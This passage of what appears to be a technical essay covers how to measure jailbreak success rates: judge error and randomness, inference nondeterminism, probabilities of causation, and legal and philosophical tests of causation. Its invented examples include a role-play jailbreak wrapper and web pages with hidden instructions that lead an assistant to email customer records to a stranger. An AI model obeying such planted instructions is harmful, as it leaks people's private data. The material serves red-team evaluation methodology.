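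Whether an attack appears to succeed can depend on randomness in the model's response or the judge's verdict. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied four attacks that normally accept a prompt after one harmful verdict. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The fall disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attribute it entirely to the judge's randomness. When they also applied the ten-verdict requirement during the search for prompts, the resulting prompts' success rates on the ten-verdict test were 12 to 30 points higher.

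*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes three runs of the same automated attack with different random seeds. The runs often succeeded on different requests. Their average agreement was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Grading identical responses twice gave an agreement of 0.93, so the search caused more of the variation than the judge did. Confirming a result therefore requires generating new responses and grading them, because regrading saved responses only corrects for randomness in the judge's grading.

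### Why temperature zero does not remove the randomness

Hosted models can respond differently to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, so one run per arm may not show the attack's effect at that setting. In principle, the response should be the same every time, because the software always picks the most probable token.

The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice.

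Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) demonstrates this with a question about the physicist Richard Feynman. The company's researchers sent the question 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations to give the same result for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

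*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports differences even without batching, when each request runs alone, because servers often reuse calculations from earlier requests that began with the same text. The number and type of processors can also matter, especially for models that reason at length before answering, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed controls the random draws used in sampling but not these numerical differences.

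Some models' responses vary much more than others'. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models, ten times each at temperature zero. Responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Responses with different wording can still receive the same verdict. In Larsen's tests at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of harmful requests, depending on the model, received different verdicts across five runs. Some of these changes came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least nine of the 81 changes occurred on requests whose five responses were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that numerical differences significantly affect tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but have a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. These differences are therefore unlikely to change a firm refusal but may change a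 borderline one.

Evaluators who run a model themselves can often use a deterministic mode, but it slows the system down. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic processing cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why deterministic modes are largely confined to debugging and verification. An agent's run is even harder to replay exactly, because its tools and environment must also behave as they did before.

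Perfect determinism would also limit the experiment, because a hundred identical responses amount to one observation and the violation rate for that exact prompt could only be 0 or 1. Most deployed models run at higher temperatures, where their behavior varies more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose verdicts changed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. To measure an attack's effect in deployment, evaluators should run both arms at the deployed system's temperature.

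### When the judge errs more in one arm

Until now, we have assumed that the judge in the invented example makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when it does. For one-shot rates,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true violation rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. The expected attack success rate (ASR) is the average rate the evaluator would report over many repetitions of the experiment.

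If the judge has the same error rates in both arms, its mistakes make the attack look weaker than it is. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). Suppose the true rate of harmful output is 10% for the plain request and 40% for the attack, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The evaluator will report about 18% and 42%, so the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24.

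Unequal error rates can create an effect where none exists. Suppose the attack is useless and the true violation rate is 10% in both arms. The judge catches 90% of real violations in each arm. It wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses to the plain request, but a third of acceptable responses to the attack, perhaps because the attack makes the model write strange text full of alarming words. The expected rates are

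- plain request: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.10
- attack: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.33 × 0.90 ≈ 0.39

These rates are almost the same as in our main example, where the attack really quadrupled the number of violations. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because the error does not average out.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different success rates for them when their true violation rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both violate the policy half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The judge catches 76% of the first system's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system.

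Real judges vary in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack. Its average success rate was 96.0% when measured by a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when measured by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

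*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels. The judges' accuracy depended on the attack and the model that produced the response, and it was often close to chance. The sample included only responses that an initial judge had flagged as harmful, so accuracy would probably be higher on the full set of responses, which includes many obvious refusals. The variation between attacks is still a concern when comparing two arms.

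Repeated tries make false positives more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, with independent errors. If a model never violates its policy but gets 50 tries per request, the judge will record a success on 39.5% of requests, compared with 1% if the model gets one try. An attack with 50 tries can therefore appear far more effective than a plain request with one, even if neither produces a violation.

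Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their permitted boundaries, uses this correction to check its main results. In our example of the useless attack, the correction recovers the true 10% from the reported 39% if the evaluator uses the error rates for the attack arm. Using the error rates for the plain request instead gives about 43%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

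Li found the same problem when comparing successive versions of coding agents, where automated tests provided the correct answers. Correcting the new version's results with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. These comparisons didn't involve jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

A simpler correction is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are violations. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends this for specialized classifiers, which flagged too many responses in its tests. It is less useful for general language models acting as judges, because they mostly missed violations, an error that precision does not measure.

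The safest approach is for people to label a random sample of responses from each arm without knowing which arm each came from. The sample must include responses that the judge cleared, since evaluators cannot otherwise estimate how many violations it missed. Adding the judge's verdicts to a small human-labeled sample may improve the estimate only slightly. In Li's study, combining the judge's verdicts with human-independent test results for 80 tasks narrowed the range of uncertainty by only 5%.

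## The probability that the prompt was needed

Even with exact rates and a perfect judge, an evaluator who picks one violating transcript from the attack arm can't be sure that the attack was needed. In the invented example, the violation rates are 10% for the plain request and 40% for the attack. From these rates alone, the evaluator can conclude only that the chance that the violation would not have happened without the attack is between 75% and 100%.

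### Necessity and sufficiency

In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities for questions of this kind. Tian and Pearl then worked out in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000) how precisely data can determine them. The definitions use potential outcomes, so every run has one verdict with the attack and one without it.

- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to runs that included the attack and ended in a violation. It is the chance that such a run would have ended without a violation under the plain request.
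- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to runs that used the plain request and ended without a violation. It is the chance that the attack would have produced one.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) applies to all runs. It is the chance that a run would end in a violation with the attack but not without it.

Suppose we had both verdicts for each of 100 runs, and 40 runs violated the policy with the attack and 10 with the plain request. At most 10 of the 40 would also violate it with the plain request, so the attack was needed for at least 30. If none of them would, it was needed for all 40. PNS is therefore between 0.30 and 0.40. Dividing the same 30 to 40 runs by the 40 that violate the policy with the attack gives a PN between 0.75 and 1. Dividing them by the 90 that do not violate it with the plain request gives a PS between 0.33 and 0.44.

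If *p*₁ is the violation rate with the attack and *p*₀ the rate without it, the general bounds are

max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀) / *p*₁)

max(0, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, *p*₁ / (1 − *p*₀))

These bounds hold when the experimenter decides which runs include the attack. Tian and Pearl show that tightening them requires further data or assumptions. When the attack raises the violation rate, the lower bound on PN is the excess fraction, which is the violation rate with the attack minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it.

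An attack can raise the violation rate even when most violations under attack would probably have happened without it. Suppose another model violates its policy in 60% of plain runs and 80% of attack runs (these numbers are also invented). PN is then between 0.25 and 0.50, so a violation under attack had at least a 50% chance of happening without the attack. PS is between 0.50 and 1, so the attack would turn at least half of the plain runs that had no violation into violations.

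The same arithmetic applies to the jailbreak tests by Maple and colleagues, if we take their rates at face value. For requests about violent crimes, where violations rose more than tenfold, about 91% or more of the violations under attack would not have occurred without the jailbreak. For sexual content, where the rate fell, the bounds on PN are 0 and 1, so the jailbreak may have been necessary for anywhere from none to all of the violations that still occurred.

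The range is narrow when the plain request rarely works. If the baseline in the main example were 1% instead of 10%, PN would be between 0.975 and 1. If the plain request never worked, PN would be exactly 1.

### Why more runs do not close the gap

A million runs in each arm would measure the two rates almost exactly. But PN also depends on how often the attack and baseline verdicts would agree given the same random draws. The evaluator never observes this, because no run in the attack arm shares its random draws with a run in the baseline arm.

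Three simple programs illustrate the problem. Each one replaces the model with random numbers between 0 and 1, and each represents a different coupling.

- The monotone program draws one number per run. The run violates the policy under the attack if the number is below 0.4, and under the plain request if it is below 0.1.
- The independent program draws a separate number for each prompt and applies the same two cutoffs.
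- The opposed program draws one number per run. The run violates the policy under the attack if the number is below 0.4, and under the plain request if it is above 0.9.

| Coupling | Violations under both | Only under the attack | Only under the plain request | Under neither | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Independent | 4 | 36 | 6 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
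| Opposed | 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

All three programs produce violations in 40% of attack runs and 10% of plain runs, so comparing the arms cannot distinguish the programs. To get a single value for PN, the evaluator must make an assumption about the coupling. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimators for two such assumptions, monotonicity and a form of independence, and warns that both may fail in practice.

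Monotonicity means that the attack never prevents a violation that the plain request would have produced. Under this assumption, PN equals the excess fraction. The assumption is risky for jailbreaks because strange wording can make a model refuse in a run where it would have answered the plain request. In Maple and colleagues' tests, three models violated less often under attack, which could not have happened if the jailbreaks never prevented violations.

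Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, declined to assume monotonicity for a similar reason. They studied 12 multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, on tasks with several intermediate steps. For each step, they gave the model the correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. On cognitive tasks, wrong answers improved the performance of 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues therefore treat their scores, which use the same formulas as above, as lower bounds on PN and PS. In one task, supplying the correct answer to a single step raised final accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65. The gain of 0.38 is 52% of the original failure rate, so the PS of that answer is at least 0.52.

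Evaluators can assume independence without realizing it. Suppose they delete the attack from a violating transcript, rerun the model many times, and count the share of reruns without a violation. In the main example they will get 0.90, the value of PN under independence. But they would also get 0.90 if the attack were useless and the violation rate were 10% with or without it, even though the lower bound on PN would then be 0. Rerunning the transcript with the attack in place would expose the error, since 90% of those reruns would also have no violation.

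*Necessary or Sufficient?* by Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) uses a score of this kind to test whether models can explain their own decisions. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models rated the risk of 100 synthetic prompts from 1 to 5 and named the three factors that had most influenced them. The researchers then deleted one risky passage at a time, submitted each shortened prompt three times, and counted how often the rating changed, a share they call PN. It differs from Pearl's quantity because it compares the original rating with fresh runs. They set the temperature to zero, which should limit random changes without eliminating them.

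When a prompt contained a jailbreak attempt, the models cited it more often than any other factor. But deleting a jailbreak attempt changed the rating less often than deleting a harmful request or a request for illegal advice. A model's explanation of why it flagged a prompt may therefore exaggerate the importance of the jailbreak.

### Information that narrows the range

Extra information, such as the rates for each request, can help determine PN when extra runs cannot. Suppose the 10% and 40% rates are averages over 100 different requests. In one version of the example, the model always answers ten of the requests, with or without the attack. It never answers the other 90 without the attack, but answers them a third of the time with it. The attack made no difference to any violation on the ten requests and was necessary for every violation on the 90, so the overall PN is exactly 0.75.

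In another version, the model answers half of the requests 80% of the time under attack and never in plain form. It answers the other half 20% of the time in plain form and never under attack. The average rates are the same as before, but every violation under attack required the attack, so PN is 1. An evaluator can tell these versions apart by breaking the results down by request.

*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from measured background factors like these. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from incomplete knowledge of how the variables affect one another. Neither approach helps much when the evaluator repeats one request under fixed settings, because only the sampler's random draws differ between runs.

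Records of what people chose to do can also narrow the range. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the excess fraction is only 0.125. Outside the experiment, half the population chooses to take the drug. Two of every 1,000 users die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

Non-users are half the population, so their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 people overall. This equals the death rate expected from the experiment if nobody takes the drug. Everyone who would die without the drug is therefore a non-user, so none of the users who died would have died without it. PN is 1, eight times the excess fraction. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers to show this effect. An evaluator could in principle combine an experiment with deployment logs in the same way, if both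 cover the same population of requests.

### Replaying a run with the same random numbers

Unlike researchers running a drug trial, an evaluator can change the prompt, keep the random numbers from the original run, and see what the model would have written. The usual method relies on the sampler described earlier, which adds a random number to each candidate token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Researchers call this the Gumbel-max model because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution. The replay has four steps.

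1. **Recover the random numbers.** *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* saves the state of the random number generator at each step, so that the software can produce the same numbers again. If nobody saved them, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues infers a plausible set from the text. For each position, it draws a total for the token that won, then draws lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting the tokens' scores leaves random numbers that would have produced the observed text.
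2. **Change the prompt.** The evaluator replaces the attack with the base request.
3. **Regenerate the response.** At each position, the model computes new scores from the new prompt and the new text so far. The software adds the recovered numbers for that position and picks the highest total. If the new response runs longer than the original, the software draws fresh numbers for the extra tokens.
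4. **Judge the result.** Saved numbers give one new response and one verdict. Inferred numbers require many repetitions, because many sets of numbers fit the same text. The share of new responses without a violation is then an estimate of PN for that transcript.

Reusing the original random seed is not enough. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* points out that the original and edited inputs can contain different numbers of tokens, in which case the random draws no longer line up.

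A one-token version of the main example shows how the replay works. Suppose the response is either "Sure", which counts as a violation, or "Sorry". The probability of "Sure" is 0.4 under the attack and 0.1 under the plain request. Each token's score is the natural logarithm of its probability. The table shows two possible runs, with invented random numbers.

| Run | Random number for "Sure" | Random number for "Sorry" | Totals under the attack | Totals under the plain request |
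|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | "Sure" 0.08, "Sorry" −0.31 | "Sure" −1.30, "Sorry" 0.09 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.2 | "Sure" 1.68, "Sorry" −0.31 | "Sure" 0.30, "Sorry" 0.09 |

Both runs produce "Sure" under the attack. In run A, removing the attack changes the response to "Sorry", so the attack was necessary. In run B, the random number for "Sure" is high enough that the model would have complied anyway. Removing the attack always lowers the total for "Sure" and raises the total for "Sorry", so it can't switch a run from "Sorry" to "Sure", which makes this the monotone coupling. Across many runs, PN is 0.75.

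Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the general property counterfactual stability. Under stability, the sampler can switch from the token it picked in the original run to another token in the replay only if the change in prompt multiplies the other token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. They prove that stability implies monotonicity when there are only two outcomes.

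Other samplers give the same probabilities without this property. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, which change to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One sampler lays the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one that contains a random point. If the original draw picked the second outcome, the point was between 0.25 and 0.50. After the change, that stretch of the line belongs to the third outcome, so the replay switches to an outcome that has become less likely, even though the probability of the original outcome has not changed. If the fourth outcome is placed before the third, the replay switches to the fourth instead. Both orders give the same probabilities, so data cannot determine which one is right.

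Even with a Gumbel-max sampler, a full response need not follow the monotone pattern. Stability applies to one token at a time, and after one token changes, the model computes every later score from different text. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, researchers renamed a story's captain from Lyra to Maeve and replayed the random numbers. The new story began like the original but ended differently. Replaying many attack transcripts and averaging the results could therefore give a PN anywhere between 0.75 and 1. Common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens also remove the guarantee of stability.

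The choice of noise model is an assumption too. Ravfogel and colleagues justify theirs on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on human decisions. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* reports Haugh and Singal's objection that stability suits some applications better than others and that researchers should justify it with knowledge of the subject.

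If an evaluator's own software uses Gumbel-max sampling, the replay does show what that software would have produced with those numbers. But if a developer replaced the sampler with another that has the same probabilities, PN might change even though the model would violate its policy just as often. Blame for a violation probably should not depend on such a detail. The bounds avoid this problem because they hold for every sampler with the same rates. They also require only verdicts, whereas replaying a response requires the model's token scores.

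Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that this kind of replay preserves tokens rather than meanings. In their example, an agent in a text adventure sees a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the alternative scenario, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. The replay makes option 2 more likely because the agent picked it before, although a cautious agent would now choose something else. The same problem could arise with jailbreaks, since "Yes" might begin a harmful answer to the attack but a harmless reply to the plain request.

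They instead sort responses into categories that keep their meaning in both situations, then carry over the category rather than the tokens. They tested this by changing the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments. With the small model GPT2-XL, the most likely emotion in the text changed in 32% of cases under token-level replay and 2% under their method. This comparison favors their method because it uses the emotion categories to build the alternative text.

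Preserving the category is also not obviously right for attribution, because choosing a category is another way of choosing a coupling. If the category is "violation", the method is designed to make a violation under the plain request more likely than its usual 10%, which would push PN below 0.90.

### The doubled-risk rule

Courts faced the same problem with drugs, vaccines and radiation, and some adopted a simple rule. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, a given case among exposed people is more likely than not due to the exposure. The rule follows from the lower bound on PN, which we can rewrite as

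PN ≥ 1 − 1/RR

where RR is the relative risk, *p*₁ divided by *p*₀. A relative risk of 2 gives a lower bound of 0.5. In the main example, the attack multiplies the risk by 4, so the bound is 0.75.

*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a page on the Schachtman Law blog, collects US rulings on this rule. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California heard a case about people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination. The court held that a more than twofold increase in risk was enough to meet the plaintiff's burden of proving causation. But in 1999, a federal appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in a radiation case.

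An exposure that fails the test may still have made a difference. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, stresses that the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of causation. When the relative risk is below 2, that probability may still exceed 50%, and courts need other evidence. Even when the relative risk is above 2, the calculation assumes that the plaintiff resembles the people studied.

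Violations by language models can be common, unlike most diseases. For a rare disease, the upper bound on PN is 1, so a low relative risk leaves the question open. The upper bound falls below 1 when the violation rates with and without the attack add up to more than 1. With rates of 60% and 80%, as in the example, the relative risk is 1.33 and PN cannot exceed 0.50, so the evaluator can rule out that the attack was more likely than not to have been necessary. Red teams could use the lower bound as a threshold for calling an attack effective, as we discuss under success criteria.

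### Causes that only speed things up

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) object to using the excess fraction as the probability of causation. They distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure contributed to the disease. Some etiologic cases would have occurred anyway, but later.

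They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukemia within 20 years, six of them in the last five years. Suppose the radiation made every case appear five years early. Without it, the last six cases would have fallen outside the 20-year period and the other 18 would still have occurred within it. The excess fraction is 6/24, or 0.25, but radiation contributed to all 24 cases. Suppose instead that the radiation caused six cases outright and had no effect on the other 18. The excess fraction is again 0.25, but now it equals the share of cases to which radiation contributed. Comparing the soldiers with a perfect unexposed group would reveal the six excess cases but not whether radiation contributed to the other 18.

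This difference matters in law. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an exposure as a cause whether the harm would otherwise have happened later or not at all. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* draws on Greenland's arguments to conclude that plaintiffs should not have to show a doubled risk. Schachtman Law replies that the objection may be correct in principle, but that plaintiffs must prove it applies. Where there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people differently, researchers can study that subgroup and apply the relative-risk test to it.

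With language models, the number of tries takes the place of time. Suppose an attacker in the main example would keep trying until something worked. The best-of-*k* rates calculated earlier give an excess fraction of 0.75 for one try, about 0.34 for ten and less than 0.01 for 50. An attack that succeeds on the first try may have saved the attacker nine more attempts, but the excess fraction for 50 tries barely reflects that. Evaluators who report an excess fraction should therefore state how many tries it covers.

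Greenland and Robins also give an example of preemption, in which a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. If the shell would certainly have killed him had the bullet missed, PN for his death within the next minute is 0, even though the bullet killed him.

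## Backup causes and duplicate causes

Under the simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. The bullet in Greenland and Robins's example killed the soldier but fails this test, and an attack can likewise produce a violation and still fail it. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an attack passes the test, so an attack with a low PN may still have contributed to the violation.

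Two invented cases show how the test fails for language models. For now, we assume the evaluator can replay each run with its original random draws, so every change to the input has one definite result.

- **Two pages.** The assistant that leaked customer records has read two web pages, and each contains hidden instructions to email the records to a stranger. Either page would have been enough. If we delete one, the assistant still obeys the other, so neither page passes the but-for test. Philosophers call this overdetermination.
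- **Role-play.** A user wraps a harmful request in a role-play scenario, and the model gives the harmful answer in character. With the same random draws, it would also have answered the plain request, in its own voice. Deleting the wrapper leaves a violation, so the wrapper fails the test, although the model wrote the whole answer in the character that the wrapper supplied. This is preemption, and the model's own tendency to answer is the unused backup.

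### Chains of dependence

In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) applied the but-for idea to each link in a chain of events. When two events both happened, the second depends causally on the first if the second would not have happened without the first. One event causes another if a chain of these dependences connects them. The last event in the chain may depend on the one just before it but not on the first.

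In the role-play case, the chain would run from the wrapper to the character to the harmful answer. The model would not have adopted the character without the wrapper, so the first link holds. To test the second, we suppose that the wrapper was present but the model did not adopt the character. If the odd wording would then have made the model refuse, the answer depended on the character, and the wrapper was a cause. Lewis's own solution to preemption, reprinted with *Postscripts to "Causation"*, has this form, because the first cause would still have blocked the backup even if the middle step had been missing.

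But the model might have dropped the character and answered in its own voice, in which case the second link fails and the wrapper does not count as a cause. Lewis's verdict on the wrapper therefore depends on how the model behaves when a jailbreak fails, which seems a strange basis for judging one that succeeded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory in response to doubts about preemption.

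No chain of dependence connects either page to the email. If we remove any step between page 1 and the email, page 2 still produces the email, and the same is true with the pages swapped. On the 1973 account, then, neither page caused the leak.

### Sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that handles duplicates better, called NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were actually present and were together enough for the effect, but would not have been enough without it.

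Page 1, the assistant's access to email and its tendency to follow instructions in web pages are together enough to produce the leak. This set of conditions doesn't include page 2, so without page 1 the remaining conditions are not enough. Page 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is page 2.

The role-play wrapper also passes, but the unused backup may pass too, because the harmful request and the model's tendency to answer it were both present and together were enough for a violation. Lewis objected that a family of theories with nearly the same definition has trouble distinguishing a genuine cause from "a preempted potential cause", which would have produced the effect if something else had not.

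A defender of NESS can reply that the sufficient set must have actually operated, and that the model's tendency never did. This reply gives the right verdict, but we can use it only if we already know which process produced the output.

### Holding the backup still

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that works out the route from the causal model. It has three clauses:

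- **AC1.** The proposed cause and the effect both happened.
- **AC2.** Some change to the proposed cause would have removed the effect, provided that we hold some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the first two clauses.

In symbols, AC2 requires that

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*] ¬φ

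Here *M* is the causal model, *u* the background conditions, and φ the effect. AC2 requires that the effect does not occur when we set the proposed cause *X* to a different value *x*′ and hold the variables *W* at their actual values *w*. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

The role-play case needs three equations:

```
in-character answer = wrapper
own-voice answer    = tendency AND NOT in-character answer
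violation           = in-character answer OR own-voice answer
```

In the actual run, the wrapper and the tendency were both present, and the model answered in character and not in its own voice. The table shows what happens when we change one thing at a time.

| Change | Held at its actual value | In-character answer | Own-voice answer | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
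| Remove the wrapper | Nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the wrapper | Own-voice answer (no) | No | No | No |
| Remove the tendency | Nothing | Yes | No | Yes |

If we remove only the wrapper, the backup produces the violation instead. But the model gave no own-voice answer in the actual run, and AC2 lets us hold that fact fixed. Removing the wrapper then removes the violation, so the wrapper is a cause. No similar choice makes the tendency a cause, because the in-character answer is a violation whatever else we hold fixed.

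For the two pages, AC2 fails if we remove only one, because the other is still there at its actual value. Removing both prevents the leak, so the pair is the cause, and Halpern calls each page "part of a cause". Two earlier versions of the definition also allowed the other variables to take values they did not actually have. Under those versions, we can suppose page 2 is absent while testing page 1, so each page is a cause by itself. Schaffer uses "individualism" for the view that each duplicate is a cause and "collectivism" for the view that only the combination is. He observes that philosophers have rarely discussed the question in depth.

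The modified definition separates two situations that call for different repairs. If the assistant had needed to read both pages to leak the records, each page would have been a cause, and blocking either would have prevented the leak. With duplicates, either page is enough to produce the leak, so the team has to block both.

Contributions can also be unequal. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, the two together are the cause, but neither is a cause by itself. If it takes 80, company A is the sole cause, because its share was enough and B's was not. Halpern notes that, in law, one would typically want to count B as a contributor even then. In the same way, a weakly worded page would not count as a cause beside a strongly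 worded one.

| Test | Each of the two pages | Role-play wrapper | Model's unused tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lewis (1973) | Not a cause | A cause only if the wrapper would have blocked the backup even without the character | Not a cause |
| NESS | A cause | A cause | A cause, unless the set must have operated |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Part of a cause | A cause | Not a cause |

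Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and he defends his own as useful for examples like these.

### Producing a violation and being needed for it

In the role-play case, the attack produced the output but was not needed for it. Evaluators who write that a prompt "caused" a violation could mean either that it produced the violation or that it was needed, so they should say which. The claim that it was needed is stronger. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of the definition, but the role-play wrapper shows that a cause need not be a but-for cause.

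A filter on role-play would not have prevented this violation, because the model would have answered the plain request. A developer who asks about the filter is asking whether the attack was needed, and here it was not.

An attack can matter even when it was not needed, because the backup that made it unnecessary may later be removed. Suppose the developer retrains the model so that it no longer answers the plain request. The role-play wrapper could still produce the violation by the same route as before. A team that had ruled out the wrapper because it failed the but-for test would not expect this.

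### Adding chance

Evaluators can rarely replay a run exactly, so they usually rely on probabilities. *Overlappings* (Schaffer 2000) shows that asking whether the attack made the violation more likely is not an adequate substitute for the but-for test.

In one example, Merlin casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana independently casts a spell with a 0.5 chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen does not. Morgana's spell raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 0.5 to 0.75, but it failed, because the queen would also have become a frog if it had worked.

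Schaffer finds the same pattern in physics. A box contains an atom of uranium-238 and an atom of radium-226, and either can emit an alpha particle. If the box later contains an alpha particle, a thorium atom and the original radium atom, the uranium decayed. The radium's presence made an alpha particle more likely, but this one came from the uranium.

Evaluators can deliberately give each test page an extra effect that plays the queen's role. Suppose one page tells the assistant to send the records and mark the task complete, while another tells it to send the records and open a support ticket. If the assistant sends the records and marks the task complete but opens no ticket, the second page probably failed. This test works only if the assistant follows each page's instructions completely or not at all, just as each spell either works completely or fails. If the assistant followed the second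 page's instruction to send the records but didn't open a ticket, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the page had failed.

Without such side effects, there may be no fact about which spell caused the outcome. Some philosophers hold that one of them must still have caused it, even if no other fact about the world settles which. Schaffer disagrees. He accepts that both spells contributed to the chance of the outcome and that there is no further truth about which one caused it. An evaluator has more facts to examine in a language model's computation than in a spell, but those facts may still not settle which input caused the output.

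Raising the probability is not necessary for causation either. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, imagines two mafia bosses who each order the killing of a police chief. Corleone sends Sonny, who has a 0.9 chance of shooting and, if he shoots, a 0.5 chance of killing the chief. Barzini sends Turk, who gets an opportunity only if Sonny does not shoot. Turk then has a 0.9 chance of shooting and a 0.9 chance of killing the chief if he does. With both orders in place, the chief's chance of dying is

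0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.531

Without Corleone's order, the chance of the chief's death would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because Turk, the better marksman, would have had his turn. Sonny shot and killed the chief, so Corleone's order caused a death that it had made less likely. Barzini's order raised the chance of death from 0.45 to 0.531 but did not cause the death, since Turk never fired.

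Fenton-Glynn's definition gives these verdicts by adapting the original Halpern-Pearl clauses. The cause and the effect must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. The central clause has two parts:

- With the variables off the cause's route held at some chosen values, the cause raises the probability of the effect.
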